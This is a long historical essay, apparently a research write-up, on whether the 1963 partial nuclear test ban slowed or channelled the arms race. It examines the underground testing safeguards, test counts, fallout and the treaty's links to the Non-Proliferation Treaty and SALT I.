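The American movement revived in the late 1970s, about fifteen years after the test ban. Wittner attributes this to contamination from nuclear power plants, the end of the Vietnam War and renewed hostility between the superpowers. Civilian nuclear power, which Boyer says had once calmed fears of the bomb, was now reviving them. The freeze campaign grew quickly after Ronald Reagan became president. In June 1982 nearly a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that put it on the ballot, and polls found support of 70% to 80%. In western Europe, where NATO planned to install new American missiles, the protests were larger still. Wittner estimates that five million people demonstrated in the autumn of 1983.

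The public was afraid of war. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. In June 1985, 23% named fear of war and international unrest as the country's most important problem, more than named unemployment (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The revival of concern suggests that any effect the 1963 treaty had on public concern was not permanent. The treaty could still have delayed pressure for a deeper agreement by many years, during which both sides put multiple warheads on their missiles.

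Wittner gives considerable evidence that protest changed policy, though it did not produce a freeze and the first new missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration had wanted. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that winning the money for them had required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". The administration also kept within the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty that it had denounced. In October 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

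Wittner was addressing a Canadian network that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, and he mostly quotes officials who support his case, some of them recalling events years later. Better evidence dates from 1958, when John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, argued for halting nuclear tests because peoples throughout the world were "sharply opposed" to them. Dulles was thinking of foreign opinion as much as American, which helps to explain why his government stopped testing although, by Graham's figures, most Americans would have let it continue.

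In 1981, partly to calm the protesters, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would install no intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. Several NATO leaders, including Margaret Thatcher, agreed because they expected Moscow to refuse. It did at first, but Mikhail Gorbachev later accepted, and the treaty he and Reagan signed in 1987 eliminated the whole class of missiles. A proposal meant as a safety valve led to a deeper agreement because the protests had made it hard for Western governments to withdraw the offer once Gorbachev accepted. Shultz recalled that reversing the American position would have been "political dynamite".

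By then the demonstrations had shrunk, but officials still worried that large protests might return. Under Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, the American and British governments wanted to modernise short-range nuclear missiles in western Europe, but several allied governments resisted because they feared reviving the protests. James Baker, the secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that NATO "could not afford another crisis over deploying nuclear weapons". Meanwhile, disarmament groups had resumed protesting against the tests that the 1963 treaty had left legal, and from the mid-1980s they held large demonstrations at the American test site in Nevada.

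## The price of ratification and the move to underground testing

The underground tests that drew protesters to Nevada in the 1980s were part of the bargain that won the Joint Chiefs' support for the 1963 treaty. Their terms are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a secret paper of 12 August 1963. They asked for four safeguards:

| Safeguard | What the government had to do | What happened later |
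|---|---|---|
| A | Run a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests | Tests continued until September 1992 |
| B | Maintain modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists | The laboratories outlived testing |
| C | Stay ready to resume open-air tests promptly, if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or if national security required it | Rockets stood ready on Johnston Island in the Pacific until 1975; Congress cut off the money in 1993 |
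| D | Get better at detecting violations and at following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work | Later treaties kept this commitment |

Better detection was the only safeguard that could also help bring about a comprehensive ban, since it would make one easier to check. Safeguard A conflicted with the promise in the treaty's preamble to seek an end to all nuclear tests.

Kennedy confirmed the safeguards in a letter of 10 September to the Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the letter's "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" were instrumental in winning over Dirksen, and with him the Senate. The treaty passed with 14 votes to spare, so Kennedy may have conceded more than he needed to. But he couldn't know the margin in advance, and some of the 80 senators who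 voted for the treaty probably did so because the Chiefs supported it.

The Chiefs worried most about a "euphoria in the West" that would make Americans and their allies less willing to pay for defence. Stone later made much the same point about the public, but he regretted the loss of support for disarmament. The safeguards protected the weapons programmes against this change of mood, while no similar list of commitments backed the preamble's promise to keep negotiating.

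### The military budget

Officials told senators not to expect the treaty to save money. Senator George Aiken asked McNamara whether it might at least hold the military budget steady. McNamara said it would have no effect, and warned against being "lulled into a false sense of security". General Earle Wheeler, the army's chief of staff, said that the treaty did not lessen the Soviet threat and that the safeguards would add to an already large budget. LeMay expected the treaty to push the budget up. Stone's New York Review of Books essay, which collects this testimony, also quotes Senator George McGovern, who had proposed moving $5 billion from strategic weapons to social needs. McGovern complained that a casual observer might think the Senate was approving the treaty to speed up the arms race.

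LeMay's forecast was wrong at first. Bunn's list of reciprocal gestures includes cuts in both sides' defence budgets soon after the treaty, and the large increase later in the decade was mainly for Vietnam. Spending on tests also fell in real terms. The Atomic Energy Commission told Stone that tests had cost about $206 million in the fiscal year 1964 and would cost $226 million in 1971, a rise of 10% over a period when American consumer prices rose by about 30%.

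### Counting the tests

Stone's comparison of 98 American tests before the treaty with 210 between then and April 1970 covered only tests the government had announced. The government had kept many others secret and disclosed 204 of them in December 1993. Norris and Cochran (1994) included these in *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992* and counted 331 tests before the signing, 215 in the open air or under water and 116 underground.

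The United States carried out a little over 300 tests between the signing and early 1970. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015) lists 278 from 1964 to 1969, including three carried out jointly with Britain. Another 18 took place in the last months of 1963, and a few more in early 1970. Stone had suspected that the official figures were too low, and cited a Swedish institute's finding of 13 apparent tests in Nevada during three months of 1964, when the government announced five. He didn't realise that the count from before the treaty was wrong by much more.

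His ratio of more than two to one is therefore wrong. The United States carried out slightly fewer tests in the seven years after the treaty than in the eighteen before it, but its testing rate rose from an average of 18 a year to about 45.

The table below shows the number of tests by period. American figures include the joint tests with Britain. The Soviet figures, and the division between open and underground tests, are based on estimates in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*.

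| Years | US, open air or under water | US, underground | US tests a year | Soviet, open air or under water | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–57 | 104 | 7 | 16 | 48 | 0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 77 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–62 | 39 | 69 | 54 | 136 | 2 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964–68 | 0 | 232 | 46 | 0 | 75 |
| 1969–73 | 0 | 160 | 32 | 0 | 99 |

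American testing was nearly three times as frequent in the five years after the treaty, 1964 to 1968, as it had been from 1951 to 1957. Those earlier years are a fairer baseline than 1958 to 1962, the five years before the treaty. The United States carried out 185 tests from 1958 to 1962 and 232 from 1964 to 1968, an increase of a quarter, but a moratorium kept American test sites idle from the end of October 1958 to the middle of September 1961. If one counts only the months when the United States was testing, the earlier rate was about 87 tests a year, and the treaty appears to have cut it by almost half. That rate was inflated, however, because in 1958 and 1962 the government was hurrying to finish tests before an expected halt.

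Soviet testing fell instead, from 172 tests in 1958 to 1962 to 75 in 1964 to 1968, so Stone was wrong that the total volume of testing increased if he meant both countries. He was also wrong if he meant explosive power. Norris and Cochran estimate that all American tests up to 1992 released the equivalent of 180 million tons of TNT. About 141 million tons of that came from tests in the atmosphere, nearly all between 1952 and 1962. Underground tests made up 80% of American tests but released only about a fifth of the total explosive power.

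### Testing without the treaty

The United States began moving its tests underground before the treaty. Until 1958 it had tested in series with gaps between them, but in September 1961 it began testing in Nevada all year round. From then until the end of June 1963 it carried out 94 underground tests, or about 52 a year, compared with an average of 46 a year in the five years after the treaty. The last American nuclear weapon test in the atmosphere took place on 4 November 1962. The four open-air events of 1963 in the table were joint experiments with Britain on the ground.

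The safety-valve view predicts that underground testing would increase once the treaty banned tests in other environments. U.S. underground testing had already increased before the treaty. Officials may have hurried some of the tests in 1962 and early 1963 because they feared a comprehensive ban, in which case the rate might have dropped without Safeguard A. The prediction better fits the Soviet Union, which had tested underground only twice before the treaty and did so about 15 times a year afterward.

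Without the treaty, the United States would probably have run much the same underground programme and added a series of open-air tests every year or two. Seaborg was already planning one for 1964. The treaty therefore reduced the total amount of testing, but a lasting comprehensive ban would have prevented about 720 American tests and nearly 500 Soviet ones that the treaty allowed. The Chiefs' "aggressive" programme slowed over time, to an average of 17 American tests a year in the 1980s.

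### Warheads for MIRVs and missile defence

Stone's most serious charge was that underground testing perfected MIRVs and ABMs. In 1963 nobody knew how much engineers could learn from underground tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the treaty would leave the Soviet Union with a lasting lead in very large weapons, and that both sides would know less than they wanted about the effects of explosions. They were less worried about missile defence. They told the government that the American system did not depend on atmospheric tests, though the finished version would be worse without them.

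Underground tests were more useful than many had expected. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, said that without the tests since 1963 the country's missiles would have been "at best" a fraction as effective against defended targets as Poseidon and Minuteman III, the first two American missiles with MIRVs. He also thought that an effective ABM would most likely have been impossible without them. The Congressional Research Service quotes this as evidence of the value of underground testing. Walske was defending a programme he helped run, but his claim about ABMs has good support. In November 1971, six months before signing the ABM Treaty, the United States exploded a five-megaton device more than a mile underground in Alaska to test the warhead of Spartan, one of its two ABM interceptors.

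MIRVs needed nuclear tests for only part of their development. The device that releases the warheads one at a time and the guidance that aims them could be tested on missiles without a nuclear explosion. Engineers needed nuclear tests mainly to make the warheads small and light and to check whether they would survive the radiation from an interceptor. According to Norris and Cochran, a new warhead in later decades took about six tests, and the MX missile's took ten. A few dozen of the hundreds of tests that the treaty allowed could therefore have been enough for the first MIRVs.

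A comprehensive ban would probably have made MIRVs heavier and less reliable, but would not have prevented them. It might have affected missile defence more, and that would have mattered for MIRVs too, since a main argument for putting many warheads on a missile was that they could overwhelm interceptors. But the Chiefs believed in 1963 that the Soviet Union was ahead in missile defence, so American planners might have wanted MIRVs even if neither side could test.

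Whether the arms race needed underground tests also depends on what the tests were for. Norris and Cochran estimate that 75% to 80% of them each year were for developing new weapons. Tests to check that old warheads still worked were rare, and since 1970 only eight of some 300 tests had been used to correct defects in weapons already in service. This supports the critics, because a ban on underground tests would have done little to weaken existing arsenals but would have made new designs much harder to develop.

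### The fall in fallout

The treaty's clearest benefit was to health. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly 5% of the dose from natural sources. By the end of the century it had fallen to about 0.005 millisieverts. Doses were much larger near the test sites, for instance in the Marshall Islands and in the American states downwind of Nevada.

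Estimates of the deaths from these tests differ widely. The government study mentioned earlier estimated radiation doses and the cancers they would be expected to cause, and put American deaths at more than 11,000. In his working paper *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, the economist Keith Meyers compared death rates in counties that had received more and less fallout from Nevada, and estimated several hundred thousand additional deaths. His number may be higher because dose models miss some kinds of harm, but it may also reflect other differences between those counties. The true figure could be far from either estimate.

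Both figures concern tests that had already taken place, so neither measures the lives the treaty saved. Most of the open-air tests in Nevada were over by 1958, and the last was in July 1962. The treaty prevented further open-air tests, above all more of the very large explosions in the Pacific and the Soviet Union, which spread debris around the world. If Meyers is even roughly right about the harm from the Nevada tests, preventing another decade of open-air testing was worth far more than the government's estimate implies. The chance of a comprehensive ban would then have had to be much higher to justify holding out for one.

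Some fallout continued after the treaty because France and China carried out 69 atmospheric tests after 1963 and underground explosions sometimes leaked. In December 1970 the American test Baneberry released 6.7 million curies of radioactivity into the air, and the government then set up a panel to review the containment of every test in advance. The United Nations describes the fallout from a fully contained underground test as negligible compared with that from an atmospheric one.

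### The cost to new nuclear states

The treaty also made developing nuclear weapons more expensive for other countries that joined. A test in the air needs an aircraft or a tower and an empty place. For an underground test, American engineers spent about a year drilling a shaft hundreds or thousands of feet deep, lowering the device with its instruments, and refilling the hole with layers of gravel, sand and epoxy to hold in the gas. The instruments had to send their data up cables in the fraction of a millisecond before the explosion destroyed them. By 1981, the canister holding the device and instruments could cost more than a million dollars.

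The historian Richard Rhodes thinks this expense helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. But in a memorandum described by the National Security Archive, a research institute, American officials judged that a country could build a simple Hiroshima-type bomb without testing, though it would need tests for a thermonuclear one.

India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out all their nuclear tests underground, so the expense of this method did not stop a determined government. It may have discouraged others, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Joint Chiefs judged that the possible gains against proliferation and the chance of widening the split between Moscow and Beijing outweighed the technical disadvantages.

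### Later bargains

Presidents used the same method for later treaties. In June 1972 Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, told Congress that he could support the SALT I agreements only if it also paid for new strategic weapons, chiefly the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, and Reagan revived it four years later. The first Trident submarine entered service in 1981, four years after the SALT I freeze on launchers lapsed.

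When the Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty by 98 to 0 in 1990, it attached revised safeguards with milder wording, which called for "effective" underground tests instead of aggressive ones. Bill Clinton offered six safeguards for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1995, including modern laboratories and the ability to resume testing. As in 1963, the Joint Chiefs made the safeguards a condition of their support. In 1999 Senator Joseph Biden proposed writing them into the Senate's resolution, because a president's promises do not bind later presidents, but the Senate rejected the treaty.

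Congress had already set up a programme in 1993 to maintain warheads without nuclear explosions, so the laboratories kept their funding even though the treaty failed. A defender of the bargain can point out that the programme made it easier for the United States to go without testing from 1992 onwards.

In 2010 Barack Obama's government raised its planned spending on the weapons laboratories and plants to about $85 billion over ten years while it sought Senate approval for New START. It especially wanted the support of Jon Kyl, the leading Republican on the subject. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 to 26 that December, with Kyl voting against it. Some of this money would have gone to ageing plants in any case, and Congress provided somewhat less than planned in the first years. Even so, the bargain left a lasting imbalance, because New START's limits have lapsed while work on the new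 generation of American missiles, submarines and bombers continues.

According to the Congressional Research Service, such bargains recur because arguments for and against a treaty seldom change a senator's vote, but an offer of something in return can, and a few undecided senators may decide the outcome. It also notes that neither side is fully satisfied with the offers, because some supporters of a comprehensive ban think that strengthening the laboratories undermines the ban's purpose, and opponents doubt that governments keep their promises once the treaty has passed.

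## Whether the 1963 agreements led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT

Kennedy accepted the Joint Chiefs' safeguards to secure a treaty that he presented as the first of a series. Three lines of agreements followed the summer of 1963. The hotline led to other measures against accidental war, and the test ban came before both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I. Assessing each step means distinguishing between what the negotiators took from the 1963 agreements and what would have led them to agree anyway.

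Much of the evidence comes from a confidential history, since declassified, that officials of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025) compiled around the end of Johnson's presidency. The agency usually wanted to go further on arms control than the Pentagon, and the history describes their disputes from the agency's point of view.

### From the hotline to the risk reduction centres

The hotline was the only item in a larger American package that Moscow would accept. In 1962 Washington had also proposed advance notice of major military movements, observation posts to guard against surprise attack, and exchanges of military missions. In the spring of 1963 the Soviet government agreed to negotiate the hotline but would discuss the rest only as part of general disarmament. The hotline's success did not soon change this position. In 1964 Moscow insisted on tying observation posts to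 the removal of nuclear weapons from Germany and to cuts in foreign troops in Central Europe. The two alliances did not agree to give notice of large manoeuvres until 1975, at Helsinki, or to allow inspections of them until 1986.

The hotline's first serious use came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Alexei Kosygin, Khrushchev's successor as Soviet premier, wrote to Johnson on the first morning, and the two exchanged about twenty messages in six days. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson used the line to explain that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to investigate. Two days later Kosygin warned that Moscow might act militarily if Israel did not stop advancing into Syria, and Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Israel accepted a ceasefire that day. The line's designers intended it for messages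 like Johnson's about the aircraft, but Kosygin also used it to make a threat, and nobody can tell whether the crisis would have gone worse if the two leaders had communicated through their embassies.

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, one adding satellite circuits to the hotline and the other on nuclear accidents. The second obliged each side to guard against unauthorised launches, to tell the other at once about any unexplained nuclear incident, and to give notice of test missiles that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other. The two sides were to send urgent messages over the hotline, so the accidents agreement depended directly on the 1963 memorandum. However, special groups attached to the SALT delegations worked out both agreements. The talks on limiting weapons therefore produced the next small measures, whereas the stepping-stone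 view predicts that small measures lead to such talks.

In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Centre in each capital, an idea that the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted since early in the decade. Staff at the centres exchange routine notices over their own link, which leaves the hotline to heads of government. They first handled the notices of missile launches required by a 1971 agreement, and later those required by the treaties that eliminated or reduced missiles. The texts of these agreements show how each step followed from the one before. None of these steps limited a weapon, but they helped the treaties that did by giving inspectors and officials a reliable place to send their notices.

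### Non-proliferation before the test ban

The idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is older than the test ban. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2018) traces it to a Western disarmament plan of August 1957. Ireland then took it to the United Nations. The United States reluctantly supported the Irish resolution of 1959 and voted against the next one, because it was worried about NATO's nuclear arrangements. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously approved a third, which called for an agreement that nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire them.

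American and Soviet negotiations on a non-proliferation agreement began in March 1962, seventeen months before the test ban was signed. Rusk suggested a joint declaration, but Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, objected that it would still let West German forces have nuclear weapons under NATO command. That issue held up the treaty for more than four years.

The test ban nevertheless made it harder for more countries to develop nuclear weapons. Stone, in The New York Review of Books, called it "the first non-proliferation pact", since the other countries that signed could test only underground, which was costly. Kennedy said in March 1963 that he feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. His advisers were less sure that a ban would help. Burr and Montford report that Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, expected China to continue its nuclear program regardless of what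 Moscow did, and that some advisers thought a limited ban only "worth a try" because a new nuclear state could still test underground. According to a Hoover Institution history of American arms control, both superpowers saw this weakness, and it was one reason they had wanted a complete ban.

### China's test and the NATO force

China refused to sign the test ban and exploded its first bomb, in the atmosphere, on 16 October 1964. The ban had not stopped the country that worried Kennedy most, and China's bomb did more to bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty than the ban had. In August, with the Chinese test approaching, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had warned the Committee of Principals, the senior officials who decided American arms control policy, that the world might soon have ten nuclear powers and later twenty. A committee under Llewellyn Thompson recommended that the United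 States privately assure India of its support if China attacked. After the test, Johnson publicly promised support against nuclear blackmail to countries that did not seek nuclear weapons.

American officials still disagreed about whether to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In November 1964 Rusk asked the Principals whether Japan and India might sometimes be better off with them. McNamara doubted that either country would ever have a suitable deterrent. Johnson asked Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, to lead a committee on the question. In January 1965 the committee urged Johnson to seek a non-proliferation treaty quickly and to back it with a comprehensive test ban and limits on America's own strategic weapons. Johnson kept the report secret, and his government took up the treaty long before the test ban or the limits.

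The test ban could have helped by showing that a treaty was worth having without China, as Gromyko concluded in September 1963. But in June 1964 Rusk still doubted that the Senate would approve a non-proliferation measure without Chinese participation, although it had approved the test ban without China nine months earlier. That summer the State Department accepted that it would have to drop the requirement that China take part, because China would clearly refuse.

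Supporters of the stepping-stone view count the parallel cuts in fissile material of 1964 among the results of the test ban. The cuts were loose and unverified, and they unexpectedly led American officials to ask for more verification. Khrushchev had promised to stop building two plutonium reactors, but the agency's officials doubted that he kept the promise. In December 1964 Seaborg cited the uncertainty as a reason to write international inspection into any non-proliferation treaty.

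The main obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty was the multilateral force, a plan for ships armed with nuclear missiles that several NATO allies would own and crew together. Washington saw it as a way to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own, and in April 1964 Johnson wanted negotiations on the force finished by the end of the year. Gromyko told Rusk that Moscow would regard the force as a "hostile act". West Germany would not renounce nuclear weapons until the force existed, and the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that permitted it.

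Most European governments also disliked the plan, and it was ceasing to matter by August 1965, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). NATO instead gave the allies a part in nuclear planning. By September 1966 the United States was ready for a treaty that ruled out the force, though Johnson refused to abandon it publicly. Gromyko got round this by proposing that the treaty state only what it prohibited. By December the negotiators had tentatively agreed on the first two articles, which forbid nuclear states to transfer nuclear weapons and other states to receive or make them.

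The Americans' allies had not seen the wording and objected strongly. The West German chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, publicly attacked William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Inspection was even harder to agree on, because several western European countries already inspected one another and did not want a second set of inspectors. In May 1967 the Americans decided to submit a draft that left the inspection article blank. The Soviet reply took nearly two months, apparently because of the Arab-Israeli war, and on 24 August the two governments presented separate but identical texts in Geneva.

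The test ban explains little of this sequence. The non-proliferation treaty took from it the withdrawal clause and the arrangement by which Washington, London and Moscow jointly sponsored a treaty for other countries to sign. The test ban had probably also made the American and Soviet governments a little more used to drafting together. But the non-proliferation treaty became possible because the United States gave up the NATO force, and China's nuclear test made it urgent. It is easy to imagine such a treaty in the late 1960s without the test ban, though perhaps with more quarrelling over its form.

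### Article VI and the promise of 1963

The August 1967 draft had no article on disarmament, only a statement in the preamble that the parties intended to end the arms race. Several of the countries that would renounce nuclear weapons wanted more. India said that the nuclear powers should stop producing fissile material for bombs. Italy and Japan suggested a right to leave the treaty if five years passed without progress. Rusk told the Italians that he could not negotiate this with Moscow. The two superpowers offered a conference after five years to review the treaty, and in January 1968 they added an article on disarmament. That March, at Sweden's suggestion, they strengthened the article and added a paragraph to the preamble recalling that the parties to the 1963 test ban were determined to end all nuclear tests "for all time".

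Article VI obliges every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The "early date" applies only to ending the arms race. Because the duty is to negotiate, a government can argue that it has complied even if the talks fail. The National Security Archive quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan, who finds it "amazing that anyone ever took it seriously", and the scholar Steven Miller, who reports that states without nuclear weapons strongly believe the nuclear powers have not shown enough good faith.

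Warhead counts support the complaint for the treaty's first two decades. The world had about 39,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. The total has since fallen to about 12,000, which the nuclear powers cite as evidence of compliance. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the obligation includes concluding negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested its largest bombs, sued nuclear states on that basis in 2014. The court dismissed the three cases it took up because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them, so it never ruled on whether those states had complied.

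The promise in the preamble had one large effect, in 1995. Germany, Italy and others had resisted a permanent treaty, so the negotiators had limited it to 25 years, after which the parties had to decide whether to extend it. The parties extended it indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers accepted a programme that included finishing a comprehensive test ban by 1996, a deadline that negotiators met. The aim of a complete ban appears in the 1963 treaty, the 1968 preamble and the 1995 bargain, and this is the best evidence that a partial agreement on testing helped bring about a deeper one. The bargain worked because states without nuclear weapons could still withhold the extension, and the end of the Cold War made it much easier to strike. Once those states had granted the extension, they could no longer use it to press the nuclear powers to ratify the ban, which is the danger Myrdal's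 Swedish government had seen in 1967.

### Proposals to limit missiles

The attempts to limit strategic weapons between the test ban and the opening of SALT went as follows:

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | American: freeze the numbers and types of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences | Moscow refuses |
| 1964 | Soviet: scrap all but a small "umbrella" of missiles at the start of general disarmament | Washington refuses |
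| 1964 | American: both sides destroy 30 medium bombers a month for two years | Moscow refuses, saying this is not serious disarmament |
| Late 1964 | American officials: halt new land-based missile and ABM sites for two years | The Principals do not approve it |
| March 1967 | American: begin talks in Moscow on launchers and missile defences | No reply |
| June 1967 | Johnson and McNamara urge talks on Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey | Kosygin says he must consult Moscow |
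| July 1968 | Both governments announce that talks will begin | Postponed after Soviet forces invade Czechoslovakia |
| November 1969 | SALT opens in Helsinki | SALT I, May 1972 |

Johnson's freeze proposal of January 1964 matters most for Stone's charge that Kennedy's government wasted the good will of 1963. It grew out of the older negotiations on general disarmament. The agency had sought approval for a separate 30% cut in missiles and bombers, and the freeze emerged after its colleagues rejected that. But the summer of the test ban did influence some of the thinking. A White House list of options from the same month, which the State Department has published, included an agreement not to deploy missile defences, modelled on the October 1963 understanding about weapons in orbit.

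Moscow attacked the freeze because it would have allowed the NATO force and left out shorter-range missiles. In August, when the Americans explained how they would check it, the Soviets called the inspections excessive. The Soviet ambassador had told Thompson that the general position was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The more basic Soviet objection was that a freeze would preserve American superiority. Stone cites an estimate of about 75 Soviet intercontinental missiles in early 1963, less than a sixth of the American total.

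The Soviet alternative was also one-sided, but in Moscow's favor. Gromyko proposed that each superpower keep a limited number of missiles, perhaps fewer than 100, until disarmament was complete. This would have immediately ended the American lead and removed American bases abroad, while leaving Soviet superiority in conventional forces in place. He would not give a number until Washington accepted the principle. Each government offered to stop at the point that suited it, and better relations since the test ban did not change either side's interests.

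The American proposal was not ready to sign either. Officials had not settled how many inspections to ask for or how to treat missile defences. They expected negotiations to take three or four years, by which time they thought the NATO force might exist. A late 1964 plan to halt new missile sites looks more promising, because it relied on each side's own means of monitoring and might have stopped the Soviet build-up early. It would still have left Moscow far behind, and the Americans never offered it.

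### Parity and missile defence

By 1968 the Soviet Union had closed most of the gap. Bill Downs CBS's *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016) reproduces Downs's broadcast of 1 July 1968, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature and Johnson announced the coming talks. Downs reported that Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles had more than doubled in 1967, to over 700, and might since have matched the American total of more than 1,000. The United States kept a large lead in submarine missiles. With a rough balance on land, a freeze would no longer leave Moscow behind, and this explains the Soviet change of mind better than anything in the test ban.

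Missile defence gave Washington its own reason to hurry. In November 1966 McNamara said that the Soviet Union had begun to deploy ABMs, and in December the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, indicated that Moscow was interested in limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. In January 1967 Johnson wrote to Kosygin to argue against missile defence. Kosygin disagreed, telling a press conference in London that a defensive system did not cause the arms race but prevented people from dying.

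At Glassboro McNamara explained that each side could always overcome a defence more cheaply than the other could build it. Kosygin was shocked, and insisted that any talks cover both offensive and defensive weapons. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* attributes his reaction to the German invasion, which had convinced Soviet leaders that they must never leave their country undefended again. It also notes that McNamara looked hypocritical because his government was asking Congress to pay for an ABM system. According to the Wilson Center's summary, James Cameron's *The Double Game* attributes such contradictions to the gap between what American presidents privately believed about nuclear weapons and what they thought voters and Congress demanded. In September 1967 McNamara announced a light defence, chiefly against China.

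Soviet leaders moved from Kosygin's view to signing the ABM Treaty in five years. Adler's network of experts may explain part of this change, but the ordinary Soviet motives he also lists are a simpler explanation.

Satellites removed the other old obstacle, the dispute over inspection. In 1963 Khrushchev remarked that both sides could now photograph each other from space. The freeze proposed in 1964 still required inspectors, but the American offer of March 1967 relied only on national means of verification, despite doubts at the CIA and among the Joint Chiefs. Better satellite cameras did more to bring about this change than the test ban's example of a treaty without inspectors.

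The Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed more visibly to SALT than the test ban did. The United States and the Soviet Union announced the missile talks on the day they signed the treaty, when they needed to show other countries that they took Article VI seriously, and the ABM Treaty's preamble refers to their obligations under that article. But private exchanges about missile talks had begun in December 1966, a year before Article VI existed.

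### What SALT I left free

The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968, hours before Johnson was to announce a trip to begin the talks. He tried to revive the plan, but his term ended in January 1969, and Nixon took most of his first year to prepare. The delegations then met alternately in Helsinki and Vienna until May 1972.

SALT I's freeze allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and up to 950 on submarines, while the United States was allowed 1,054 and up to 710. The Americans accepted the lower limits partly because the agreement left out their bombers and their aircraft and missiles based in Europe. Both sides could also replace old missiles with better ones and, most importantly, fit them with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). American strategic warheads rose from roughly 5,700 in 1972 to about 8,500 in 1977, and the Soviet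 Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s.

*Preponderance Lost*, a chapter in a biography of the strategist Paul Nitze, describes how SALT I restricted missile defences but not MIRVs, the independently targeted warheads that the Americans had built to defeat them. In 1967 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had been willing to discuss limits on MIRVs, but the Joint Chiefs opposed any limit on missile improvements. Flight tests began in August 1968. In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspection, which Moscow always refused. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested any, proposed to ban their production and deployment but allow tests, and each side could predict that the other would refuse.

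*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a Wilson Center study of these talks, calls this Nixon's and Henry Kissinger's "MIRV mistake". Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs. SALT I illustrates the safety-valve view's fourth mechanism better than the test ban does, because competition moved from launchers to warheads and grew there. The argument that the test ban led to SALT I is weak. The ban contributed a cooperative mood and a few precedents, but parity, satellites and the cost of missile defence can explain the talks without it.

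### The six years

SALT opened more than six years after the test ban was signed, but the American government had sought limits on missiles much earlier. It proposed a freeze within six months of the signing and pressed for talks repeatedly in 1967. Moscow refused or did not answer, and its complaints were about American superiority, inspectors and West Germany. This suggests that the treaty did not cause the delay on missiles, although Kimball and Boese, who favour arms control, think it "unexpectedly tempered" government action towards further agreements as well as public pressure.

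Stone's version is more convincing, because the way Kennedy's government had promoted the treaty gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to catch up before they negotiated. But they had already learned the dangers of inferiority in the Cuban crisis, and would very probably have built up their forces without the treaty. The agency judged that Vietnam delayed the missile talks less than one might expect, though the war ended the parallel cuts in military budgets. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and Nixon's preparations caused the last fifteen months of the delay.

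The treaty made the delay more harmful. Underground testing continued, and by the time the talks opened, the United States had MIRVs and was unwilling to give them up. Talks in 1965 or 1966 could have dealt with MIRVs before anyone had flight-tested one, if the Soviet Union had been willing to negotiate from a weaker position.

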